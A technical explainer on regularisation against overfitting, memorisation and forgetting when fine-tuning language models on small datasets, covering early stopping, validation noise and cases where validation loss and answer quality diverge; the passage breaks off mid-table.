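# Regularisation techniques against overfitting in small-data language model fine-tuning

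## What goes wrong when a language model is fine-tuned on few examples

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over a vast body of text. Developers then adapt it to a particular use, such as answering questions in a house style or writing code for one company's tools. They commonly do this by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on prompts paired with good responses. Each pair is a demonstration, and the behaviour the demonstrations show is the target task. Good demonstrations are expensive and take expert time to produce, so a developer may have only a few hundred. A model with billions of weights can memorise them, do worse on new examples of the same task, or lose abilities it had before. Regularisation means the measures developers take against these problems.

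### Imitation and its loss

SFT is imitation. The model receives a prompt and the part of the response that comes before a given token, and training raises the probability that it assigns to the token the demonstrator actually wrote next. A language model produces text one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the loss for one demonstration is

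$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the response, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before $y_t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under a model with weights $\theta$. This form of the loss uses the prompt only as context and does not score the model's predictions of it. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token given a probability of 0.5 by the model adds 0.69 nats, and one given 0.99 adds 0.01.

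Dividing the total loss by the number of tokens makes long and short responses comparable. Many papers report the exponential of this average, called the perplexity, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes as the common measure of how well a model predicts text. An average loss of 0.69 nats is a perplexity of 2, the same as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step.

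According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from training models after pretraining, a few thousand demonstrations are enough to teach format, phrasing and the general shape of a good answer, but not why the expert's path was good or what to do when a situation matches no example. This is because the loss measures only how well the model predicts the training responses. It reaches its minimum of zero when the model gives every token in those responses a probability of 1, and can therefore recite them all. The loss has no term for any other prompt, whether similar or unrelated, so any change in the model's behaviour on those prompts is a side effect.

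### How few examples, against how many weights

A small dataset here means a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 demonstrations. One of the models they compared it with was fine-tuned on 52,000. They also found that a model with 7 billion weights trained more stably on at least 2,000.

Their 1,000 demonstrations come to about 750,000 tokens, including prompts, so a model with 65 billion weights has about 87,000 weights for every token. In pretraining, tokens outnumber weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 tokens for every weight.

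The comparison can also be made in bits. Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, or 234 billion bits for a model with 65 billion weights. Seventeen bits are enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 128,000, so the 750,000 tokens of demonstrations need at most 13 million bits, even without using patterns in language to compress them. The model could therefore store the demonstrations about 18,000 times over. With the lower estimate of 2 bits per weight in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), the factor is still about 10,000.

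This calculation is rough because Morris and colleagues trained their models from scratch, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, whereas a pretrained model's weights already store what it learned in pretraining. Still, a model has enough capacity to memorise a small fine-tuning set. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues on text, models memorised individual samples until their capacity was full, and only then began to replace samples with general patterns. A few thousand demonstrations are too few to cause that change. Fine-tuning on so few works because the model already learned general patterns in pretraining.

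### Memorisation, overfitting and forgetting

Memorisation is the ability to reproduce training responses token by token. A model overfits when its results improve on the training demonstrations but get worse on held-out examples of the target task. Forgetting is the loss of an ability or behaviour that the model had before fine-tuning.

Writers often conflate overfitting with a decline on other tasks. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, warns that fine-tuning models for a specific task may lead to overfitting, "which in turn reduces their ability to generalize to other tasks", and then discusses forgetting. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) more usefully distinguishes overfitting, which concerns only new examples of the kind the model trained on, from a decline on other tasks.

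Imagine a developer who trains a model for one epoch (one full pass over the demonstrations), saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights), and continues from it in four different ways. Her scores, all invented, might look like this:

| Model | Training loss | Validation loss | Judge's score on new prompts (0–10) | Training responses recited | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.9 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 0% | 65 |
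| After one epoch | 1.4 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 0% | 65 |
| Memorisation alone | 0.1 | 1.5 | 7.0 | 90% | 65 |
| Overfitting alone | 1.1 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 0% | 65 |
| Forgetting alone | 1.2 | 1.4 | 7.3 | 0% | 52 |
| Memorisation, with loss and judge in conflict | 0.1 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 90% | 65 |

A model that memorised without overfitting would have learnt the names, figures and phrases in its demonstrations by heart, but its answers to new prompts would be unchanged. A model could also overfit without memorising. For example, if most of the demonstrations happen to be long, it might learn length as part of the task and pad its answers to new prompts, even though it cannot recite a single training response.

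Forgetting alone is well documented. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) observed it after training on only 1,000 examples. Jin and colleagues found something similar in a card game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Accuracy under a changed rule fell while loss and accuracy on held-out games under the training rule were still improving. However, they measured the fall from the best checkpoint during fine-tuning, so the model had gained some of the lost ability through fine-tuning. Their training set was also far larger than a few thousand examples.

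A model can also overfit its fine-tuning data while forgetting almost nothing from pretraining. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* when they mixed 1% of pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. The training loss still went to zero, which indicates memorisation, and the validation loss still fell and then rose again, which indicates overfitting.

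Real runs resemble the last row of the table. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 300 hard science questions. Between the second epoch and the tenth, the perplexity of the held-out reference solutions rose from 4.5 to 40.5, while the share of correct final answers stayed between about 22% and 25%. The model overfitted badly by validation loss but not by accuracy, so a claim of overfitting means little unless the measure is specified.

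### Measuring each failure

To measure overfitting, the developer trains on most of the demonstrations, the training set, and holds back the rest as a validation set for comparing checkpoints and settings. A careful developer also keeps a test set for a final check, since the validation score of a checkpoint chosen for that score tends to slightly overstate its performance. With few demonstrations, it is hard to make any of these sets large enough. Holding back 50 out of 500, for example, leaves a tenth less data for training.

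For memorisation, the simplest sign is a training loss close to zero, and the most literal test is to enter the training prompts and count the responses that come back word for word. Neither settles the matter. Morris and colleagues point out that a model asked for 2 to the power of 100 may give the exact answer from its training set because it can do arithmetic. Their own measure compares the trained model $\hat\theta$ with a reference model $\theta$ that stands in for general knowledge of the data, and counts the bits that the trained model saves in encoding a sample $x$:

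$$\text{mem}(x) \approx \log_2 \max\{p(x \mid \hat\theta),\, p(x \mid \theta)\} - \log_2 p(x \mid \theta)$$

Few developers have a suitable reference model, but the gap between training and validation loss is a workable substitute, because a general improvement in the model should lower both, while memorising the training examples lowers only the training loss.

Validation loss, one of two competing measures of overfitting, is the average negative log-probability per token, in nats, that the model gives to the held-out demonstrations. It takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text. It is also fairly steady because 50 responses of 500 tokens supply 25,000 predictions, though neighbouring ones are not independent. However, it measures only how probable the model finds the reference wording. In the card game, several equations can be correct for the same four cards,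 but the loss counts only the one in the data.

The alternative is to measure generation quality by having the model answer held-out prompts and having people, a judge model or a checking program score the answers. This is closer to what users will get. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers on the better of two answers almost as often as crowd workers agreed with each other (78% against 82%, with half credit where only one of the two called a tie). But small prompt sets make these scores noisy. If a model passes half of 50 prompts, the standard error of the pass rate is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 50}$, or about 7 percentage points, so a gap of five points between two checkpoints could easily be chance.

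To detect forgetting, a developer has to test the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same material, which must be unlike the demonstrations. One measure is loss. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as a much higher loss on out-of-domain data after fine-tuning than before, and Bethune and colleagues track the loss on pretraining text. The other measure is the change in benchmark scores. Riemer and colleagues average scores on six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, programming, truthfulness and instruction-following. The instruction-following benchmark, IFEval, gives the model instructions and uses a program to check whether it followed them.

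Such an average can hide a steep fall in one ability, and it covers only the abilities someone thought to include. None of the six benchmarks tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests, although *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) lists safety and alignment behaviour among what fine-tuning can degrade. Riemer and colleagues suspect that practitioners rarely test general abilities after fine-tuning. Without such tests, the "forgetting alone" run in the table would look like the best of the four, because it matches the disputed run on answers and beats it on loss.

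### Regularisation, by what it limits

Regularisation is anything that keeps training from fitting the demonstrations as closely as it could. In its textbook form it adds a penalty to the loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

where $R$ grows as the model does something undesirable and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Many of the measures in use leave the loss alone and change the procedure, so it is more helpful to sort them by what they limit.

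| What the measure limits | Measures | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The length of training | Early stopping | The developer keeps a checkpoint from before the model has fitted the demonstrations fully |
| The size of steps | Lower learning rate | Each update moves the weights less |
| The precision of inputs | Noisy embeddings, dropout | Random noise blurs the vectors that represent the tokens, or random parts of the network's internal signals drop to zero |
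| The directions in which weights may move | Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | The original weight matrices stay frozen, and training adjusts only a product of two thin matrices added to them |
| The distance they move | Weight decay, distance penalties, KL penalties | Weights shrink towards zero at every step, or the loss grows as the weights or the output probabilities depart from those of the starting model |
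| The data in the loss | Replay | Text like that of an earlier training stage joins the demonstrations |

The categories overlap. Using a lower learning rate or stopping earlier usually leaves the weights closer to their starting values, and Bethune and colleagues treat replay as a penalty too, with the loss on pretraining text in place of $R$.

A more important difference is whether a measure takes account of the starting model. Early stopping on validation loss does not. In the "forgetting alone" run, validation loss is still falling, so a rule that stops training when the loss rises would let training continue while the model loses general ability. Distance penalties keep the model close to its earlier weights, KL penalties keep it close to its earlier outputs, and replay continues to train it on earlier data. Plain weight decay takes no account of the starting model, because it pulls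 the weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values.

Practical recipes combine several of these measures, so a good result doesn't show which of them mattered. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used a low learning rate, weight decay, and dropout that rose from zero in the bottom layer to 0.3 in the top layer, then chose a checkpoint by hand based on the model's answers to 50 held-out prompts.

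## Stopping at the lowest validation loss

Zhou and colleagues picked their checkpoint by reading answers. The more usual rule, early stopping, is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. It takes four steps:

1. Split the demonstrations at random into a training set and a validation set, and keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split.
2. Measure the validation loss before training and at regular intervals during it, and save a checkpoint at each new low.
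3. Stop after a set number of evaluations in a row without a new low. This number is called the patience.
4. Restore the checkpoint with the lowest loss.

The simplest version has a patience of one and stops at the first rise in validation loss. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* uses a validation curve from a small neural network to show why this can be too early. The curve passes through 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400, and its lowest point is at epoch 205. Still, stopping shortly after the first deep dip, at epoch 45, would have saved about six-sevenths of the training time and raised validation error by only about 1%.

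Prechelt also compared 14 stopping rules over 1,296 training runs, on problems with between 214 and 7,200 examples. The slower rules lowered the error by about 4% on average and took about four times as long. The networks had at most 32 units in a layer, so the 4% figure can't be used to predict the gain for language models. But a run on a few hundred demonstrations is short, so a developer usually has time to use a slower rule.

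Evaluating only once per epoch could also miss the lowest validation loss. In *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024), the median training loss of a Mistral model fell by 86% to 99% within the first fifth of an epoch on three datasets. Long responses probably take longer to fit than class labels, but the minimum could still come partway through an epoch. Evaluating several times per epoch takes little compute when the validation set has 50 examples.

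### Checkpoints taken while the learning rate is still high

Developers usually lower the learning rate over the course of a run. Under cosine decay to zero, the rate at step $t$ of a run planned for $T$ steps is

$$\eta_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta_{\max}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

If a developer plans three epochs and finds the lowest validation loss after the first, the learning rate at that point is still 75% of its peak. In a run planned for one epoch, it would have reached zero. The two runs therefore produce different models, even though both have trained on every demonstration once.

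*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains the difference by comparing the loss surface to a river valley. A high learning rate moves the weights along the valley floor but also makes them bounce between the steep walls, and lowering the rate reduces the bouncing. A checkpoint from the middle of the schedule was saved before this reduction. In the pretraining experiments of *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), the best perplexity at a given number of steps always came from the cosine schedule of exactly that length.

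This can bias selection towards later checkpoints, because validation loss may keep falling as the learning rate falls, even if the extra passes over the data do not help. One remedy is to retrain with a schedule that ends at the chosen step. Another is to hold the learning rate constant, then lower it to zero in a short final phase called a cooldown, which can start from any saved checkpoint. In the same pretraining experiments, a cooldown over the last 20% of steps matched a well-tuned cosine schedule.

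In pretraining, though, most of the text in the cooldown is new to the model. In fine-tuning, the cooldown repeats demonstrations the model has already trained on, so part of the fall in training loss may be memorisation. The developer should therefore measure validation loss again after the cooldown.

### Why stopping early regularises

The textbook chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning* derives the effect of early stopping from a simple case. Take a single direction in which the weights can move, and suppose the training loss along it is a quadratic with curvature $h$ and a minimum at $w^*$:

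$$L(w) = \tfrac{h}{2}(w - w^*)^2$$

Training starts at $w_0$. The gradient is $h(w - w^*)$, so a step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta h$. After $t$ steps the weight has moved by

$$w_t - w_0 = \left[1 - (1 - \eta h)^t\right](w^* - w_0)$$

Now suppose that training runs to the end, but with a distance penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w - w_0)^2$ added to the loss. At the new minimum the two slopes cancel, $h(w - w^*) + \lambda(w - w_0) = 0$, which gives

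$$w_\lambda - w_0 = \frac{h}{h + \lambda}\,(w^* - w_0)$$

In both formulas, the factor in front of $(w^* - w_0)$ is the fraction of the way to the minimum that the weight covers. When the curvature is small, the first fraction is approximately $\eta t h$ and the second is approximately $h/\lambda$. They agree if $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$, so training for twice as many steps is like halving $\lambda$.

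With $\eta = 0.01$ and $t = 100$, the matching penalty is $\lambda = 1$:

| Curvature $h$ | Fraction covered with early stopping | Fraction covered with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

Both methods let the weights move most of the way in steep directions and very little in shallow ones. This helps because the training data constrain the weights least in the shallow directions, so noise in the data displaces the minimum most there. In linear regression with $n$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the displacement has variance $\sigma^2/(nh)$. If the true optimum lies at a distance $b$ from the starting weight, then covering a fraction $u$ of the way to the training minimum leaves an expected squared error of

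$$(1-u)^2\, b^2 + u^2\, \frac{\sigma^2}{nh}$$

The first term is the part of the real pattern that the model has not yet learned, and the second is the noise that it has. The sum is smallest at

$$u = \frac{h}{h + \sigma^2/(n b^2)}$$

which is always less than 1. It is also smaller when there are fewer examples. If the best fraction is 0.5 with 500 examples, for instance, it is 0.91 with 5,000.

The best fraction has the same form as the penalty's, with $\lambda = \sigma^2/(nb^2)$. If $b$ is equal in all directions, a single penalty strength is right for all of them. A single stopping time is exactly right for only some curvatures, but the difference is small. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proved that the error at the best stopping time is at most 1.22 times the error with the best penalty, averaged over true patterns with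 no preferred direction. With the two matched by $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$, the ratio was at most 1.69 at every stopping time. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the best stopping time came within 0.4% of the best penalty.

Ali and colleagues start from weights of zero, as is usual in regression, but the textbook chapter notes that its argument holds for any starting point. Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights, so the implied penalty is on distance from those weights.

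The derivation assumes constant curvature, a finite minimum, a constant learning rate, and plain gradient descent on the whole training set. None of these holds for a language model. The curvature changes as the weights move. A model that can fit every training token has no finite minimum, since training can always push the tokens' probabilities closer to 1. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) extends the link between early stopping and distance penalties to a loss with no finite minimum, but only for a simple model with a convex loss.

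The optimiser also matters, because most developers fine-tune with Adam or a variant, which scales the step for each weight separately. Curvature then no longer determines by itself how fast the model learns in each direction. Even for linear models, *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) finds that exactly matching early stopping requires a separate penalty strength for each parameter. The derivation therefore explains why stopping early tends to help, but a developer cannot use it to convert a stopping step into a penalty strength for a real model.

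*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) finds that early stopping helps less when training already includes a penalty that is too strong. This suggests that early stopping and penalties partly replace each other. A developer who uses a strong distance penalty should therefore expect less benefit from early stopping.

### Noise in a small validation set

With few validation examples, the lowest point on the curve may be the lowest only by chance. Suppose the developer compares two checkpoints on 50 examples. She computes the loss of each example under both checkpoints and takes the difference. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the standard error of their mean is

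$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.014 \text{ nats}$$

A gap between the checkpoints would need to be about twice that, 0.028 nats, to be unlikely to arise by chance. Neighbouring checkpoints near the bottom of the curve may well differ by less. To detect a gap of 0.01 nats by the same standard, she would need 400 validation examples, which may be more than all the demonstrations she has.

The calculation depends on using the same examples for both checkpoints, because some responses are much harder to predict than others. If individual example losses had a standard deviation of 0.5 nats and she scored the checkpoints on two different sets of 50, the standard error of the gap would be 0.1 nats, about seven times as large as with a shared set.

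When several checkpoints have similar validation losses, choosing the wrong one raises the loss only slightly. But the checkpoints may differ in other ways. A model that has trained for two more epochs has had more chances to memorise the training data and has probably moved further from its starting weights. A cautious developer can take the earliest checkpoint whose loss is within about one standard error of the lowest.

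### The cost of holding data out

A larger validation set reduces the noise but leaves fewer demonstrations for training. Prechelt gives a 2-to-1 split as an example, which would leave only 200 of 300 demonstrations for training. He says that in a real application, one would use the validation set to find a reasonable stopping time, then add it to the training set and retrain from scratch.

*Regularization for Deep Learning* points out the difficulty that the stopping time could mean either a number of steps or a number of epochs. Suppose the best checkpoint came after three epochs on the 200 demonstrations in batches of 10, which is 60 steps. On all 300 demonstrations, 60 steps make only two epochs, and three epochs take 90 steps. The formula for the best fraction implies that training somewhat longer is better when there is more data, but the developer has no held-out examples left to check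 this.

The chapter also describes a way to use all the data without starting again. The developer continues training from the chosen checkpoint on all the examples until the loss on the former validation examples falls below the training loss at which the first run stopped. According to the chapter, this may never happen. But a large language model can probably reach the target by memorising those examples, in which case reaching it would be weak evidence of how well the model handles new ones.

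Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. In the five-fold version, the developer trains five models, each time holding back a different fifth of the demonstrations for validation. The developer then trains a final model on all the data, using the average best stopping time from the five runs as a guide to when to stop. This takes six runs instead of one, which is often practical when each run is short.

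*Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) proposes using gradient statistics instead of held-out data to decide when to stop training. Its experiments cover least squares, logistic regression and neural networks, but predate the fine-tuning of large language models.

### Memorisation as a stopping signal

Another signal that needs no held-out data is how much of the training text the model can already reproduce. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, tested this signal on models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 samples, some with task instructions (instruction tuning) and some without (which they call domain adaptation).

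To test for verbatim memorisation, they give the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training sample. The model always chooses the most probable next token, and the sample counts as memorised if the next 20 tokens match exactly. They also measure partial memorisation as the share of 4-, 5- and 6-grams (runs of 4, 5 and 6 consecutive tokens) in the true continuation that also occur in the model's output, in any order.

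For example, a continuation of 20 tokens contains 48 such n-grams. If the model reproduces the first 10 tokens and then writes something unrelated, it matches 18 of the 48. The partial score is about 38%, while the verbatim test does not count this as a match.

Verbatim memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before validation perplexity or task performance reached its best value. Early stopping on validation loss therefore does not prevent this memorisation. The partial score gave some warning, because in most epochs it was already markedly higher for samples that the model would memorise by the next epoch than for samples it never memorised. This gap was larger in larger models, and widest for summarisation and instruction-following data.

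Slack and Al Moubayed then compared three ways of choosing when to stop:

- **Lowest validation perplexity.** The chosen models memorised the most, especially after instruction tuning.
- **Best task performance.** This reduced memorisation and by definition gave up no task performance, but validation perplexity was significantly worse.
- **An average partial score above 20% on the training set.** This kept memorisation lower than the other two rules did, but at a considerable cost in task performance.

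They measured that cost on six of the models, as the gap from the best task performance without any measure against memorisation. They also tried two changes to the loss. One penalises n-grams to which the fine-tuned model gives a much higher probability than the starting model did. The other, called Goldfish loss, leaves randomly chosen tokens out of the loss. The averages were:

| Measure | Samples memorised | Loss of task performance |
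|---|---|---|
| None | 18.44% | – |
| Stopping on the partial score | 8.29% | 7.80 points |
| N-gram penalty | 5.45% | 4.95 points |
| Goldfish loss | 6.05% | 5.18 points |

Stopping on the partial score more than halved memorisation. Performance fell by 7.8 points, which is a lot for most applications, although the drop is described as minimal in the abstract. Both changes to the loss function led to less memorisation and better performance than stopping did, probably because they limit the memorisation of particular passages while the rest of the training continues, whereas stopping ends all learning.

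The partial score is therefore most useful where reciting training text would itself do harm, as when the text is private or copyrighted. A developer who cares only about the target task has little reason to stop that early. The 20% threshold comes from trying several values in these experiments, so it may not suit other data.

### What validation loss leaves out

Validation loss measures how well the model predicts each token of a reference response when all the earlier tokens are correct. In use, the model continues from its own tokens, and a mistake near the beginning can derail the rest of the answer. The loss therefore does not measure whether the model repeats itself, stops too soon or reaches a wrong conclusion. It can also rise without the answers getting worse, as Ruan and colleagues found with science questions.

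The rule also does not detect forgetting, as in the invented "forgetting alone" run. If the loss on the target task keeps falling for ten epochs, training continues for all ten, and the implied penalty on distance weakens throughout.

A developer who tests for forgetting at the same intervals may find that general ability and validation loss are best at different checkpoints. She then has to decide how much general ability to give up for a better result on the target task.

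## When answers improve while validation loss rises

Validation loss can also be a poor guide to performance on the target task. To build InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with responses from hired contractors. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), validation loss started to rise after the first epoch, but training for longer improved both human preference ratings and reward model scores.

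A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number for a whole answer instead of probabilities for the next token. OpenAI trained one on rankings in which a contractor ordered four to nine answers to the same prompt. The difference between two scores is the log odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other. A difference of 1, for example, means a predicted 73% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer. The team chose its final fine-tuned model by the reward model's score on validation prompts rather than by validation loss.

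A year later, Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern with only 1,000 demonstrations. As training went on, perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples, while ChatGPT rated the model's answers increasingly helpful. Models with 7 billion and 30 billion weights showed similar trends, as did other mixtures of training data. The team therefore chose a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth of 15 epochs.

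However, perplexity and answer quality seem to have been measured on different prompts. Perplexity was computed on Stack Exchange examples, while ChatGPT graded answers to test prompts that the researchers had written or taken from Reddit. The model could have been getting worse at Stack Exchange questions and better at the others. Ruling this out requires measuring both on the same held-out examples.

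### Loss and win rate on the same examples

In *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, for 15 epochs on 4,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4-Turbo. They saved a checkpoint after each epoch and measured its loss and win rate on 100 held-out examples. The win rate is how often a judge model prefers the checkpoint's answer to a reference answer, which here came from GPT-4-Turbo. They also tested every checkpoint on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with 805 prompts.

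The win rates below are length-controlled, meaning they estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

| Epoch | Validation loss (nats) | Win rate on held-out examples | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 1.19 | 27.8% | 22.9% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 37.0% | 28.2% |
| 7 | 1.61 | 45.5% | 29.7% |
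| 9 | 1.97 | 45.6% | 29.9% |
| 10 | 2.11 | 39.5% | 28.8% |
| 11 | 2.19 | 52.8% | 29.8% |
| 12 | 2.23 | 42.8% | 28.1% |
| 15 | 2.24 | 44.1% | 30.8% |

Kaur and colleagues chose the checkpoint from epoch 11 by its win rate on the held-out examples. Early stopping on validation loss would have kept the one from epoch 2. The epoch 11 checkpoint's validation loss was a nat higher, but it won 29.77% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.5% for epoch 2.

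Two features of the experiment may exaggerate the gap. All 15 checkpoints came from one run with cosine decay, so at the end of epoch 2 the learning rate was still about 96% of its peak. A run planned for two epochs might have done better. The results from InstructGPT and from Zhou and colleagues have the same weakness, because they also come from long runs in which the learning rate fell slowly. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the demonstrations and the reference answers, and a version of it was the judge, so a checkpoint that copied its style more closely may have won partly for that reason.

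### Separate runs of one to eight epochs

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a separate model for each of 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs, so that every run completed its own learning-rate schedule.

They used 5,000 examples from each of four tasks supplied by customers, and each task had its own evaluation:

- **Support:** the share of answers that a judge model passes for following the instructions.
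- **Leasing:** the share of answers without a critical error.
- **Docs:** a grade for markup and writing.
- **Security:** how well the model's list of findings matches the expected list.

In every run with the main models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, validation loss reached its minimum by about epoch two and then kept rising through epoch eight, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. It rose faster with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

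The paper's section on epochs reports that the judged scores held or rose through eight epochs, but its conclusion reports no improvement after about two. The most cautious reading is that the six extra epochs did not harm the answers by this measure and brought little reliable benefit.

General instruction-following did get worse. The untuned 8B models scored 0.78 on IFEval. Full fine-tuning (updating every weight) on the support task lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half of the runs, most steeply on tasks with many instructions. On the extraction tasks, scores were already low and stayed flat.

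O'Neill and colleagues also tested each model on the three tasks it had not trained on. After the longest training, scores on the trained task were 0.32 to 0.66 higher than the starting model's for docs, support and security, and barely higher for leasing, where the starting model already did well. Scores on the other tasks fell in every pairing, by 0.05 to 0.44 on average.

A larger dataset did not make longer training worthwhile. With 10,000 or 15,000 examples, four epochs gave a higher validation loss than the best shorter run in all 12 cases. IFEval scores fell between one epoch and four in 10 of the 12 cases, and the average drop across all 12 was 0.15. New examples were much more useful than repeats. With the total number of examples processed held equal, replacing repeats of 5,000 examples with 10,000 different ones lowered the loss by 16% on average. A developer with only 500 demonstrations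 may not be able to get more, and the sweep did not test a dataset that small.

The win rate in Kaur and colleagues' study nearly doubled after epoch 2, while the judged scores here changed little. The likely reason is that Kaur and colleagues' model had learned much less by then. They used a learning rate of 0.000002 and batches of 64, so two epochs made only 125 steps. O'Neill and colleagues tuned the learning rate for a single epoch, and their usual value for full fine-tuning was 15 times higher. They used batches of 16, so two epochs made 625 steps. The number of epochs is therefore a poor measure of how far training has progressed unless the learning rate and batch size are also known.

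### Where lower loss does mean better answers

In the same paper, validation loss was a good guide to answer quality when the number of epochs stayed fixed. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B for one epoch with many combinations of learning rate and batch size. They compared each model's loss with its judged score on 200 test examples per task.

They measured the relationship between validation loss and score with Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 if the model with the lower loss always has the higher score, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. After they put the tasks on a common scale, the correlation was between −0.38 and −0.88 for each combination of model and fine-tuning method. They conclude that choosing a learning rate or batch size by validation loss is sound.

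Both findings can hold because the loss changes for different reasons in the two experiments. In the one-epoch runs, a high loss usually means that the learning rate was too low for the model to learn the task, or so high that training became unstable, and either problem also makes the answers worse. In the longer runs, the model has learned the task by the second epoch. The loss then rises because the model trains on the same examples again, which can make it overconfident without making its answers worse.

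The correlation also depends on the runs including some bad settings. In two of the 16 combinations of task, model and method, the eight runs had very similar losses, and the correlation was close to zero (+0.13). Loss can therefore rule out a poor learning rate, but it may not show which of two good ones is better.

Loss also does not work well for comparing answer quality across model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks, but the judges gave the Llama models lower scores.

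The judged scores come from the same evaluation that was used to create the training data. A model drafted each answer and revised it using the evaluation's feedback until it passed. Fine-tuned models that imitate this data more closely should therefore score higher almost by design, and the scores could miss faults that the evaluation was not built to catch. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this and use IFEval as a separate check.

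The other caveat is that all three authors work for Baseten, which sells model services and has an interest in showing that fine-tuning works. It has less obvious reason to favour one number of epochs over another. The data belong to Baseten's customers, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the same data.

### Agents whose success a program can check

In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to act as agents in two text-based environments. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. In ScienceWorld, it does tasks from an elementary-school science curriculum. The environment determines whether the agent has succeeded, so the result does not depend on a judge model, and a longer or better formatted answer does not improve the score.

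Task success often kept improving after validation loss started to rise, particularly on kinds of task absent from the training data. The team therefore dropped early stopping on validation loss and trained for a fixed 10 epochs on ALFWorld and 30 on ScienceWorld. They suggest training even longer when the main goal is good results on unfamiliar tasks, but they describe these findings as preliminary.

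In their other results, the models remained far weaker on unfamiliar tasks. For example, a fine-tuned Ministral 3-8B completed 98.6% of ALFWorld tasks of the kinds it had trained on, but only 34.4% of the harder kinds it had not. Fine-tuning still helped on the harder tasks, since the untuned model had completed none of them.

This result may differ from the fall in IFEval scores that O'Neill and colleagues found because the two teams tested different things. An unfamiliar ALFWorld task uses the same rooms, objects and commands as the training tasks, whereas IFEval has nothing in common with a leasing or support task. Longer training may improve an ability that the demonstrations partly teach while damaging one that they do not.

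### How the loss can rise while answers improve

The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, so a model can get more tokens right and still have a higher average loss if it becomes very confident in its remaining mistakes.

Suppose a held-out response has ten tokens. At an early checkpoint, the model gives seven of them a probability of 0.6 and ranks each first. It gives the other three a probability of 0.3 and ranks a different token first. At a later checkpoint, it gives nine of the ten a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one a probability of 0.00001.

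| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Reference tokens that are the top choice | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
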